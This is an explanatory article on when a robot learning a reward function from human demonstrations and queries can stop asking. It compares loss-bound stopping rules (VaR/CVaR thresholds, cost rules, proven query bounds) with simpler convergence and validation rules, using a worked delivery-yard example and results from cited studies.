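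One example is a factory deciding when to replace machine parts. Replacement is expensive, and the damage from waiting is small on average but occasionally enormous. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. With intermediate values of λ, the factory gives up a little average return for a large improvement in the bad cases.

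BROIL measures performance either by the return or by the margin over the demonstrator. A robot with a loss threshold should use the policy loss instead. This still gives a linear program, because the best possible return under each sampled reward function is a constant that the robot can compute beforehand. A policy that meets the threshold on the CVaR of its loss also meets it on the VaR.

However, the robot must not use the same sample both to choose the policy and to test it. A search through many policies will favour one that happens to look good on the sampled reward functions, and the bound on that policy's loss will be too low. Drawing a fresh sample for the stopping test avoids this and takes none of the owner's time.

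### How much hedging helped in larger tasks

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends BROIL to tasks with continuous movement. In one task, a robot learns from three comparisons between human-controlled runs that it should pick up rubbish and keep out of a grey border. In another, an arm has to reach a target, and no demonstration shows whether a certain region is harmful. The table gives averages per test run.

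| Policy based on | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps in uncertain region | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Average and CVaR | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The cautious policy also did the job better. In the rubbish task, the most likely reward function gave a small bonus just for being in the white area, so the robot could score fairly well by staying there. Many other plausible reward functions penalised staying there, so the cautious policy, which had to do well under those too, couldn't rely on the bonus.

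These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. For the rubbish task, Javed and colleagues report results for the value of λ that worked best, and an owner whose reward function is unknown can't choose λ that way. Training also became unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 both on average and in the bad cases, so a value slightly above 0 seems safer even for a very cautious owner.

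Researchers have proposed similar changes for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a learned reward model scores the responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic score of μ − σ²/(2β), where μ is a response's average score and σ² is its variance. Here β controls how far training may move the model from its starting point and is not the rationality parameter. With β = 1, a response with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 3, and one with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 3.5.

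Like maximin, such a score doesn't help the model decide when to stop asking. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closer to a loss threshold because it compares each policy with the best policy for the same plausible reward.

### When the bound stops falling

A single answer that leaves the bound unchanged is no cause for concern. The third answer in the first table did that, and VaR can even rise after a correct answer. If the bound stays the same for several answers, the robot should first draw more samples to tighten it or look for a policy whose bound is lower, since neither requires anything from the owner.

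If neither helps, the robot can check whether any available question could lower the bound. For each question, it assumes each possible answer in turn, reweights its sampled reward functions and recalculates the bound. Bajgar and colleagues rule out a similar calculation, with full updates of the posterior, as too slow for choosing every query, but an occasional check with reweighted samples takes much less computation. If no answer would lower the bound, more questions of the same kind probably won't help, although the check can miss pairs of questions that help only together.

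The list of past questions may show the reason. A robot that keeps returning to one state probably has the jail problem and needs a different way of choosing queries. Otherwise, the problem may be the kind of question. An owner who can't say which action is right in some odd corner of the yard may still be able to criticise a trajectory that passes through it.

Sometimes more observations of the same situation cannot lower the bound. Suppose the robot will also work in a neighbouring yard, where the short route is the same but the dry one takes only 13 steps. The owner always chooses correctly, and in her own yard she always takes the short route, so the robot knows that w is at most 6. In the neighbouring yard the two routes are equally good at w = 3, so choosing either could lose up to 3. The bound will stay at 3 however often the robot watches her at home. But if someone moves a fence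 so that her dry route also takes 13 steps, she will take that route (her w is 5.8), and the bound for the neighbouring yard will drop to 0.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this remedy in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their experts choose actions partly at random, which reveals more about the reward than perfect choices would. Even so, demonstrations in a single environment can't reveal some changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, so the learner chooses which of several environments to see a demonstration in. It first rotates through all of them, because its early estimates are too unreliable to guide the choice. After that, it asks for demonstrations in the environment with the highest estimated bound on the loss.

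In Villin and colleagues' experiments, their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The method only works if the environment is easy to change, as it is in a simulator or a laboratory where someone can move the objects around. It also can't distinguish between rewards that look the same in every available environment.

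If the bound still doesn't fall, the robot should report that it has not met the threshold. A separate bound for each starting state shows which deliveries are keeping the robot from meeting it. The owner could let it work from the front gate, where the bound is low enough, and carry the parcels from the side gate herself.

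## Setting the threshold: the price in queries and the loss that remains

Trinh and colleagues let the person who gives the demonstrations choose ε and α, and add only that 0.95 is the most common value for α. She has to weigh the loss that may remain when the robot stops asking against the number of questions she must answer before then. She can estimate both before she answers any questions.

### The loss that may remain

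When the robot stops, its loss is at most ε with probability α. Otherwise the loss could be anything up to L, the largest loss possible. The expected loss is therefore at most

αε + (1 − α)L

In the yard, L is 14. With a threshold of 1, the expected loss is at most 1.65 steps per delivery at α = 0.95, and 1.13 at α = 0.99. If w could be as high as 200, L would be 194, and the choice of α would matter much more:

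| Largest loss L | ε = 1, α = 0.95 | ε = 0.5, α = 0.95 | ε = 1, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| 194 | 10.65 | 10.18 | 2.93 |

Halving ε reduces the expected loss about as much as raising α to 0.99 when L is 14, but hardly reduces it when L is 194, because nearly all of the loss then comes from the 5% of cases that the threshold doesn't cover. An owner who faces a severe worst outcome should therefore raise α before lowering ε.

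A simple way to choose ε and α is to split the highest average loss she would accept, A, equally between the two terms, so that ε = A/2 and 1 − α = A/(2L). If she would accept an average loss of 2 steps, ε is 1 in both rows of the table, but α is 0.93 when L is 14 and 0.995 when L is 194. The higher α takes more computing because the robot needs at least 580 independent samples for 95% estimation confidence, instead of about 40. If sampling errors add another 5% to the chance of failure at α = 0.95, the 1.65 in the table becomes 2.3.

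The formula is pessimistic because it counts every loss within the threshold as ε and every other loss as L. Once the robot has a posterior, it can get a better figure by averaging its sampled losses. After the second answer in the yard, for example, the long route could lose 1, but its average loss is only 0.1. The formula is for the earlier stage, when the owner has to pick ε and α without knowing the posterior.

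An average can also give the wrong idea of a year of deliveries. The robot is wrong about w, which is the same on every trip, so the losses don't even out. With ε = 1, α = 0.95 and L = 14, the expected loss over a thousand deliveries is at most 1,650 steps, but at least 95% of owners would lose no more than 1,000. The rest could lose up to 14,000 if nobody noticed the problem.

### What a lower threshold costs

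The next table shows how many queries it takes to reach each of four thresholds in the yard, using the worst-case bound and the midpoint questions from the first example. The second column is for the owner whose w is 5.8. The other columns cover all owners, with w equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20.

| Threshold | Queries for this owner | Average queries | Most queries | Average loss left |
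|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | no limit | 0 |

This owner is a hard case because her w is close to the break-even point of 6. If it were 15, the questions could stop after the first answer at any threshold. With a threshold of 0, they would never stop for an owner whose w was exactly 6, even though she wouldn't care which route the robot took.

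The number of questions also rises in jumps as the threshold falls. Any threshold from 1 to just under 4 takes this owner two answers, so she can set it at 1 without answering more questions than she would at 3. Anyone can make a table like this before the questioning starts by drawing reward functions from the prior, simulating a person's answers for each, and running the loop at several thresholds. This takes only computing time, and it may show that a slightly higher threshold would save many questions.

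The owner in the yard never makes a mistake, so each answer halves the range. Halving the threshold therefore adds only about one question to the maximum number needed.

The number of queries rises much faster when the owner makes mistakes. Suppose the robot can only ask which route she would take, and her answers are independent and follow the softmax model with β = 1. If one route is better by a full step, she names it 73% of the time, and the majority of 11 answers is right with 95% probability. For the same 95% probability, the robot needs about 67 answers if the difference is 0.4 steps, 270 if it is 0.2, and 1,080 if it is 0.1. Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed because her choices get closer to 50/50.

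With a threshold of 0.4, the robot can skip most of this work, because it doesn't need to know which route is better if they differ by less than 0.4. Zhao and Jun (2026) can't take this shortcut in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, because they want to predict correctly which of two language-model responses people prefer, for every pair in a data set. They must assume that no pair is exactly tied, and their method concentrates on near-ties because those are the easiest to get wrong. They object to judging a reward model only by the loss of its top choice, since a model that finds the best of three responses may still confuse the other two. That objection is fair if the reward model will be used to train a language model. But the delivery robot only has to pick a route, and it loses the least when it chooses wrongly between routes that are nearly tied.

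Increasing certainty takes fewer extra answers than increasing precision. In the example with a difference of 0.2, being 99% sure takes about 540 answers, twice as many as being 95% sure. Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers. For an owner like this one, raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 also reduces the expected loss in the first table slightly more than halving ε does. This depends on the robot having the right model of her mistakes, especially when α is very high.

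### What the proven bounds are good for

Some methods come with a proof of how many demonstrations are enough. Trinh and colleagues calculated this number for two older methods that use Hoeffding-type bounds, with 95% confidence and the loss normalised by the gap to a random policy:

| Threshold | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64,963 | 146,166 |
| 0.2 | 406,014 | 913,532 |
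| 0.1 | 1,624,056 | 3,654,126 |

Both columns grow as 1/ε², so halving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 takes four times as many demonstrations. The second column is always 2.25 times the first. The numbers are large because these guarantees, like the Hoeffding-type bound in the grid-world tests, must hold for every possible reward function. Trinh and colleagues' own bound uses the reward posterior, and it came close to zero within five or six demonstrations on a small grid with four features.

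In a study with 11 people and a threshold of 0.3, Trinh and colleagues' method needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in simulation. The simulated demonstrator picked states at random, and they suspect that real people chose more informative examples. When the robot chose the states in simulation, it needed about 13% fewer demonstrations than with random states. So a simulation with random demonstrations probably overstates how many a thoughtful teacher would need to give.

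Bajgar and colleagues prove a limit on the expected number of queries for PAC-EIG, their method of asking about the regret of individual actions. Unlike earlier theoretical work on active IRL, the proof allows for a person who makes mistakes. It goes like this:

1. If no policy meets the limit yet, then by the earlier result for single actions, at least one of the |S| states has at least a (1 − α)/|S| chance of an immediate regret of (1 − γ)ε or more.
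2. Some particular alternative is then better by that much with a probability of at least (1 − α)/(|S|(|A| − 1)), where |A| is the number of actions. The robot's own action also has at least a 1/|A| chance of being the best, because the robot always picks the action most likely to be best.
3. A person behaves differently in these two cases. If the alternative is better by (1 − γ)ε, she is at least e^(β(1−γ)ε) times as likely to choose it as the robot's action. Her answer therefore gives the robot at least a certain minimum of information.
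4. The robot starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about its mistakes. Dividing this by the minimum information per answer limits the expected number of queries.

With the largest possible starting uncertainty, the limit is

4·ln 3·|A|³·(|A| − 1)⁴·|S|² / ((1 − α)·(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

When ε is small, the last bracket is close to β(1 − γ)ε, so the limit grows as 1/((1 − α)ε²). Halving ε multiplies the limit by four, raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by five, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about a hundred. If the person never makes mistakes, β is infinite and ε drops out of the formula.

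The experiment used a 10 by 10 grid with 100 states and five actions (four directions and staying put), with γ = 0.9 and β = 4. For ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the formula gives about 9 × 10¹² queries, which would take 290,000 years at one answer per second. In the experiment, νPAC-EIG, the weighted version, reached this target within 50 queries, about 180 billion times fewer. The theorem covers the unweighted version, which did worse, but that difference is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

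Most of the excess comes from the third step. In this grid, an alternative that is better by (1 − γ)ε is only 4% more likely to be chosen, and the proof combines this with the least favourable state and action. It therefore guarantees a gain of less than a billionth of a bit per answer, while the starting uncertainty is about 3,170 bits. In the earlier example with two equally likely actions, each answer gave 0.28 bits. Even at that rate, 3,170 bits would take about 11,000 answers, which is still far too many because the proof also counts uncertainty about policies the robot would never use.

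Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the limit is tight. Its main value is the proof that the method can't get stuck on an uninformative question while the loss is still too high, as the older method did in the jail square. A designer can also use the formula to see which changes might require many more questions. If the robot can reach only some of the states within about 1/(1 − γ) steps of where it starts, the number of reachable states can replace |S| in the first step. The formula is useless for forecasting how long one owner will have to answer questions, and a simulation is much better.

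The number of queries needed doesn't always grow as 1/ε² either. For Villin and colleagues' method of choosing among environments, the guaranteed loss is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations after an initial phase, so halving ε only doubles the number needed. This is probably because their experts choose partly at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the reward. A small error in the reward then causes a much smaller loss, whereas in the yard the robot either takes the right route or doesn't.

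### Asking only while it pays

An owner who cares only about saving effort doesn't need a threshold. She can let the robot ask as long as it expects an answer to save more than it costs her:

number of deliveries × expected saving per delivery > cost of the question

Suppose that w is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining range. After the first answer, the short route has an expected loss of 0.8 per trip. The answer to the second question, "is w above 5?", has an even chance of showing that the short route is right, in which case the loss is zero. Otherwise the robot switches to the long route, with an expected loss of 0.1. The average loss after the question is 0.05, a saving of 0.75 per trip. If answering is as much trouble to her as 100 extra steps by the robot, the total saving exceeds that trouble after 134 trips.

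The third question, "is w above 7.5?", shows a weakness of this rule. The robot would take the long route whatever she answered, so this question alone would not reduce the expected loss. A robot that looks only one question ahead would stop here even if it had a million deliveries to make. Yet the third and fourth questions together would cut the expected loss from 0.1 to about 0.006. Asking "is w above 6?" instead avoids the problem and becomes worthwhile after 1,000 trips.

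*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a paper on how many tools a language-model agent should acquire, expresses the same one-step comparison as a ratio. It shows that getting one more tool and then stopping is better than stopping now if the gain in value per unit of cost reaches a set rate. A cut-off on value alone can work well if all the tools cost the same. If costs differ, the most valuable tool may not give the most value per unit of cost, and a good tool further down the list can justify continuing past a poor one.

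The one-step rule can end up requesting almost no labels. *HB-PVI* (2026) uses it to decide how many labels to request, up to ten, when adapting activity-recognition software to a new person. Out of 10,152 stopping decisions, only 72 involved a label with any positive expected value, and all 72 concerned the same participant. For this participant, the method requested all ten labels at very low costs, but only one at costs above about 0.002. The figures don't show whether the labels for everyone else were really worthless or were like the third question in the yard.

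### Paying for information

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a stopping rule that weighs the cost of a question against the information it is expected to provide, instead of against loss. The robot starts from a few demonstrations and then asks the person to compare trajectories. For each possible comparison, it calculates the expected information about the reward weights, in bits, and subtracts the cost of asking. It stops when the result is negative for every comparison.

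The proof that this is the best time to stop relies on diminishing returns. Several answers together can't give more information than the sum of what each would give alone. So if the burden of each question outweighs the information it would give the robot, the same is true of any longer list of questions.

That argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance, but it can fail when the robot chooses each question based on the last answer. Suppose the owner minds either noise or mud, either a little or a lot, with all four combinations equally likely. Asking which one she minds gives 1 bit, but the robot would need 1.05 bits to justify the question. Asking "do you mind noise a lot?" gives 0.81 bits and would need 0.85, and the same is true of the question about mud. Under the rule, the robot stops at once because no single question gives enough information. But it could find out which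 one she minds and then ask whether she minds that one a lot. Together, those two questions would give 2 bits and need only 1.9.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that bits don't measure policy loss. In the yard, an error-free answer to a midpoint question always gives 1 bit, however narrow the range is. If a question must give at least 0.9 bits to be worth asking, the robot never stops asking, even after it has proved that its route is the best, and if the minimum is 1.1 bits, it never asks at all. It is also hard to say how many bits a minute of somebody's time is worth, but most owners could say how many extra steps they would accept to avoid a question.

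Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated tasks, including driving and moving a robot arm. They gave comparisons a lower cost if the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, since such comparisons may be easier to interpret. To set the basic cost, they simulated 100 users and found the cost for each user at which the rule would stop once the match between the estimated and true weights had levelled off. They then used the average of these costs for 100 new simulated users. In all four tasks, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. A constant cost gave similar results.

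So the rule works as designed, provided someone can find the right query cost. Here, finding it required knowing the simulated users' true weights, and the cost didn't reflect anyone's time. The test also didn't measure how much the resulting policies would lose. In this paper, ε is the basic cost of a query, not a loss threshold.

Their other results are more useful for estimating how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. After one demonstration and 10 comparisons, a simulated robot estimated the reward weights as well as it did after 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in the arm task. One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons, and is probably worth asking for if it takes less time than 10 comparisons. Three demonstrations weren't always better than one, and they slowed learning in the arm task, where good demonstrations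 are hard to give.

Each additional question also makes the person wait. When 15 people taught a real robot arm, the program took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and several of them complained about the delay.

### When the limit should come first

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a cost rule that measures regret, so it comes closer to what an owner needs. The search stops when no test's expected improvement exceeds its cost. To compare improvement and cost, the user sets an exchange rate. For instance, someone who would spend 1,000 seconds of computing to gain 0.01 in accuracy values each second at 0.00001 of accuracy.

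Under the cost rule, which compares improvement with cost, the expected regret plus the expected cost is provably never higher than if the search had stopped after the first test. This also limits the expected spending. Rules with a regret threshold have no such guarantee, and in these experiments two rules based on estimated regret often ran until the cap of 200 tests. The cost rule stopped before the cap in 584 of 600 runs when the search also chose its tests by comparing improvement with cost. It often failed to stop with two other ways of choosing tests, so a stopping rule that works with one way of choosing tests may not work with another.

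But the guarantee sets no separate limit on the regret. If tests take enough time or money, stopping at once is best by this measure, however bad the first setting is. That is fine for tuning software, where whoever spends that time or money also benefits from the result. It is less acceptable for the hospital robot, because the nurse who teaches it saves time by stopping early while the patients bear the loss.

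Rare disasters cause trouble even when one person bears everything. Suppose a single delivery has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing damage that the owner considers as bad as 50,000 extra steps. The expected loss is 50 steps, so a question that costs 100 isn't worth asking, even if it would remove the risk completely. If she had set a limit by the method above, with an acceptable average loss of 2, α would be 0.99998 and the robot would have to ask. (Checking a limit this strict would take about 150,000 independent samples, so an outright ban on the dangerous action may be more practical.)

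A safety limit should therefore override the cost rule whenever the loss falls on someone who didn't agree to the trade, can't be undone, or is so severe that a low average is little reassurance. While the bound is above ε, the robot keeps asking even if the answers cost more than they save on average. Once the bound is no longer above ε, the robot can follow the cost rule. With a threshold of 1, the safety limit would allow the robot in the yard to stop after two answers. But if it has 5,000 deliveries ahead, it should also ask "is w above 6?", because that question would save an expected 500 steps at a cost of 100.

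The owner should fix ε and α before the first question. Suppose she has chosen a threshold of 0.5, and the third answer leaves the bound unchanged at 1. If she raises the threshold to meet the bound whenever the questions become tedious, the robot stops when she runs out of patience. Lowering α has the same effect. After the first answer, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.9 reduces the short route's value at risk from 3.5 to 3, although the robot has learned nothing new. She may have a good reason to change the threshold, for example if she finds out that a step takes the robot half as long as she thought, but that reason should not depend on how close the bound is to the new threshold.

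She also needs a cap on the number of questions, because some loss limits cannot be reached and the proofs bound only the average number of queries. If the only possible loss is wasted steps, the expected loss at the start sets the cap, since no set of answers can save more than that. In the yard, this loss is 0.9 steps per trip. Over 1,000 deliveries that is 900 steps, so with each question counted as 100 steps, she should never plan to answer more than nine. Over 100 deliveries it is 90 steps, less than one question, so the robot should take the long route without asking anything.

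Where safety is at stake, the cap should be high enough that, for most people, the robot would meet the loss limit before reaching the cap. A simulation can estimate how high that is. In the yard, five answers are enough to prove the best route for 97% of owners, but this owner would need a cap of at least six. If the robot reaches the cap while its bound is still above ε, it should report that it has not met the limit, as it would if the bound had stopped falling.

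Xie and colleagues also guard against stopping too early by accident. They let no rule stop the search during the first 20 tests, when the model's estimates are still unstable, and in harder problems they average the stopping signal over 20 tests. Twenty extra questions would be a lot to ask of a person, but checking the bound again on a fresh sample of reward functions before stopping gives some of the same protection without taking any of her time.

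## How the rule compares with simpler ones

To compute a loss bound, the robot needs a reward posterior, a model of the owner's mistakes and a fresh sample of reward functions after every answer. Simpler rules need much less. The robot could stop once new demonstrations no longer change its policy, or once its policy correctly predicts demonstrations it has not learned from. Both ideas come from supervised active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. *From Selection to Generation*, a 2025 survey, lists stable predictions and validation performance that has levelled off among the traditional reasons to stop.

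Trinh and colleagues adapted both rules to robots and tested them against a loss bound. All three rules judged the same policy, the best one for the most probable reward function, and differed only in when to stop:

- The loss rule stops when the 0.95-VaR of the normalised loss is at most ε. The loss is a share of the gap to a random policy, and ε ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.
- The convergence rule stops when the policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row, with p from 1 to 5.
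- The validation rule sets aside every i-th demonstration, with i from 3 to 7, and stops when the policy matches all the demonstrations set aside.

The comparison included only the two settings of each simpler rule that best balanced accuracy against the number of demonstrations. This favors the simpler rules, because an owner couldn't know the best settings beforehand.

The experiments compared the rules on four simulated tasks. Two had discrete states: a grid world with four kinds of square and a goal, and a looping road with traffic and off-road patches. The other two were continuous: landing a craft on the moon, and steering a robot smoothly to a goal past a randomly placed pit of lava. The simulated demonstrator picked a random state and gave the best action there or, in the continuous tasks, the best trajectory from there.

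### Counting false stops

A false stop happens when the robot declares that it has seen enough but its true loss is above ε. The opposite mistake is to keep asking when the loss is already low enough. Trinh and colleagues combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2)

TP is the number of correct stops, FP the number of false stops, and FN the number of times the robot failed to stop even though its policy was good enough. A perfect score is 1.

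The score treats stopping too early and carrying on unnecessarily as equally bad. A robot with 90 correct stops and 10 false ones scores 0.95, and so does a robot with 90 correct stops that carries on unnecessarily 10 times. The first robot leaves ten owners with a policy worse than they allowed, while the second only takes more of ten owners' time. Where safety matters, the share of stops that are false is a better measure, and the first robot's share is 10%.

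The two simpler rules also have no setting for ε, the loss the owner allows. The same stop can be correct if the owner allows a loss of 0.5 but false if the owner allows only 0.1, and neither rule gives the owner a direct way to set the stricter limit.

### What happened in simulation

In the two discrete tasks, the loss rule had an F1 score close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed fewer demonstrations than the loss rule, with a median difference of 12%, but its F1 score was much lower. Since it stopped sooner, false stops probably account for most of the difference in F1 score.

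In the continuous tasks, the loss rule needed fewer demonstrations than either simpler rule. Trinh and colleagues think this is because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations in these tasks. The most probable reward function kept changing, so the simpler rules kept requiring more demonstrations, while the loss rule could stop as soon as the policy was good enough under nearly all the reward functions that fit. The validation rule was accurate in these tasks, but only after many demonstrations.

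Statistical tests over all the thresholds confirmed that the loss rule was more accurate than the convergence rule. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the loss rule and the validation rule, so the case for the loss rule over validation rests on the demonstrations it saves. The conditions also suited a bound computed from a posterior, because the demonstrator never made a mistake and the robot knew which features mattered. (A separate test with mistaken demonstrations belongs to the next section.)

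The version that measures improvement over an existing policy did about as well. In the discrete tasks, its F1 score fell from 1.00 when the required improvement was 20% to 0.97 at 40% and 0.95 at 60%. It fell because the robot more often kept asking when its policy was already good enough, which is a safer mistake than stopping too early. In the continuous tasks, the score was 0.99 throughout.

This version needed demonstrations in 67% of the states in the discrete tasks, or about six trajectories in the continuous ones, and the loss rule needed similar numbers. On a 5 by 5 grid, 67% is about 17 squares, which is a considerable burden. Letting the robot choose the states reduced the demonstrations needed by 13% in both versions without lowering accuracy, which would bring 67% down to about 58%.

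### Eleven people and two tasks

The user study used only the grid world and the driving task, with a loss threshold of 0.3, p = 3 and i = 5. Eleven people from a university campus taught the robot six times each, once for every combination of task and rule, without knowing which rule was in use. In the grid world they taught a reward function the experimenters gave them, and in the driving task they made up their own. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's policy matched what they had intended.

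| | Loss rule | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid world: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant against both rivals in both tasks. The differences in ratings were not.

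The convergence rule needed the fewest demonstrations in the discrete simulations, but here it needed two to three times as many as the loss rule, possibly because people's more informative demonstrations lower a loss bound quickly but also change the policy, which restarts the convergence rule's count. The choice of p also matters, since a value of 1 or 2 would have ended the questioning sooner.

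The study is good evidence that the loss rule can save real people time on small tasks, but weak evidence about safety. The ratings reflect only what people could see in a policy, and policies are often hard to judge. The published results also don't include the true loss of the final policies, although the reward functions were known.

Even if none of 11 independent stops had been false, the true rate of false stops could have been as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 people with no false stops.

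### When an unchanged policy means little

The convergence rule can end the questioning because the demonstrations all carry the same information. For example, watching the owner at home can't bring the loss bound below 3 for the neighbouring yard described earlier. The robot's policy for that yard soon settles, so the rule ends the questioning. If the policy has settled on the short route, the robot will lose 2.8 steps on every delivery there. A robot with a loss threshold of 1 would keep asking.

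An unchanged policy is evidence for stopping only if the demonstrations could have changed it. Suppose the robot's policy has a dangerous gap that only one state in 50 would reveal. Five demonstrations from random states would miss it 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would require p = 149 demonstrations.

Lu (2026) measured this effect in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, using an artificial task where a teacher gives exact yes-or-no labels. The learner had to decide when it could do without the teacher and still have an error of at most 2%. Most inputs came from a common set, and a small share came from the full range of cases. A learner that had mastered only the common set got half of that small share wrong.

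| Share from the full range | Error if only the common set is mastered | False stops when predictions stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

At 10%, the unfamiliar cases were common enough to break the limit but rare enough for the predictions to settle without them. At 1%, missing them hardly affected the average, but an owner whose limit applies to the worst starting state couldn't rely on the second row.

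The same thing happens with real data. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 methods for deciding when to stop screening scientific abstracts for a review. A program shows reviewers the most promising abstracts first, and they want to stop when they have found nearly all the relevant ones. Many stop after a long run of irrelevant abstracts. Across 81 data sets and a range of settings, reviewers using this rule would find only about a third of the relevant abstracts on average. The rule can stop them too early because the program often runs out of one group of relevant abstracts and finds nothing for a while before it reaches the next.

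A method called CMH never missed its target in these tests. The user sets a target and a confidence level, much like ε and α, and CMH stops only when it can statistically reject the hypothesis that too many relevant abstracts remain. With a target of 95%, reviewers who had reached the target still read, on average, about a third of the remaining abstracts before stopping. One of the paper's eight authors helped to invent CMH, but the test was broad and the rival method's failure was too large for small choices in the set-up to explain.

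### Why stability works better for classifiers

In supervised active learning, stability rules have a much better record. *Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021), the source of the two rivals in the robot experiments, compared 13 stopping rules on nine data sets. Only six of the 13 stopped in every test with support vector machines, a common type of classifier. The six included two stability rules, which wait for the classifier's predictions to settle, and both tended to stop near where accuracy levelled off. With neural networks, one of these two failed to stop on one data set.

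The difference probably arises because active learning can check whether a classifier's predictions are stable on a large pool of unlabelled examples, similar to those the classifier will meet later. It also requests labels for the hardest examples. Trinh and colleagues' simulated demonstrations, by contrast, came from random states, and many could not have exposed a bad policy. Most comparisons of classifiers also count every error equally, whereas one wrong route may lose the delivery robot 0.2 steps and another 14.

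Pullar-Strecker and colleagues choose between rules by total cost:

cost = (1 − accuracy) × cost per error × number of predictions + cost per label × number of labels

For a year of mammograms, with an assumed 336,000 predictions and costs of $10,742 per error and $13.60 per label, a gain of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy is worth $3.6 million. That would pay for about 265,000 labels, so rules that stop late do best. For an advertiser with 2,000 predictions and costs of $20 per error and $1 per label, the same gain would pay for only 40 labels, so stopping earlier makes sense.

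The stability rules have settings too, but an owner can't easily translate them into a loss, because they measure agreement between successive classifiers and two bad classifiers can agree perfectly. *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2014) lets the user choose between aggressive stopping, which saves labels, and conservative stopping, which protects accuracy. The usual setting is an agreement of 0.99.

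*Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2021) comes closer to a loss bound. Its rule limits how much one more label could change the classifier's error on new data, but it doesn't limit the size of the error itself.

### Stopping when answers bring little information

Other recent rules depend on how much information the next answer is expected to provide. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a person's values from survey answers and uses them to steer a language model's choices. The system stops asking when the best remaining question is expected to provide less than a set fraction of the information expected from the best first question. On World Values Survey data, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement that all the answers would have given, while standard adaptive testing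 kept at most 42%.

Standard adaptive testing also chooses its questions differently, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the stopping rule. The information in VISTA is about the answers the system has to predict, which makes it more useful than general certainty about the person. But the fraction is relative to each person's starting point, so someone who was very hard to predict at first may still be hard to predict when the questions stop.

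*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) compares three ways to decide when experts can stop checking wildlife data. The expected gain from another check and how much the posterior had recently changed were both better guides than a standard MCMC convergence test. That test shows whether the sampling is reliable, but a reliable sample can still come from a very wide posterior. A delivery robot should use such a test to decide whether to trust its bound, but not whether it has asked enough questions.

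A fixed budget is the simplest alternative. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning practitioners frequently rely on fixed training budgets and other rules of thumb. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, where a person compares options in pairs to find the best one, a loss rule saved between 11% and 36% of the extra comparisons that a fixed cap allowed. For 15 options the cap is 30, so the rule would save roughly 3 to 11 comparisons. This is a useful reduction, but a fixed budget is reasonable when questions are quick and a bad decision is easy to reverse.

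### What held-out demonstrations are good for

The validation rule compares the robot with its owner, unlike the stability and information rules. However, it only counts matches and ignores how much a mismatch would lose. If a goal lies up and to the right on an open grid, going up first is as good as going right first, so a robot that picks one fails the test whenever the owner picked the other. A robot that loses 14 steps from the side gate passes if all the held-out deliveries start at the front. If one delivery in 100 starts at the side gate, 20 random held-out deliveries would all miss it 82% of the time.

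People's mistakes in demonstrations also cause false alarms. In the user study, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid world were suboptimal. At that rate, five held-out demonstrations would include at least one mistake 53% of the time, and the rule would then reject a perfect policy. The first check can also be far too easy to pass. With i = 5 it uses a single demonstration, so a policy that is right in only 60% of states has a 60% chance of passing.

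A version with a proper guarantee needs far more data. Lu tested one that required 252 fresh labels without an error at each of up to eight checks. It never stopped falsely. But when 10% of inputs came from the full range, it used an average of 1,033 labels, compared with 27 for the stability rule. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues object that collecting labels only for validation defeats the purpose of active learning. Their objection is stronger when an owner has to demonstrate every delivery.

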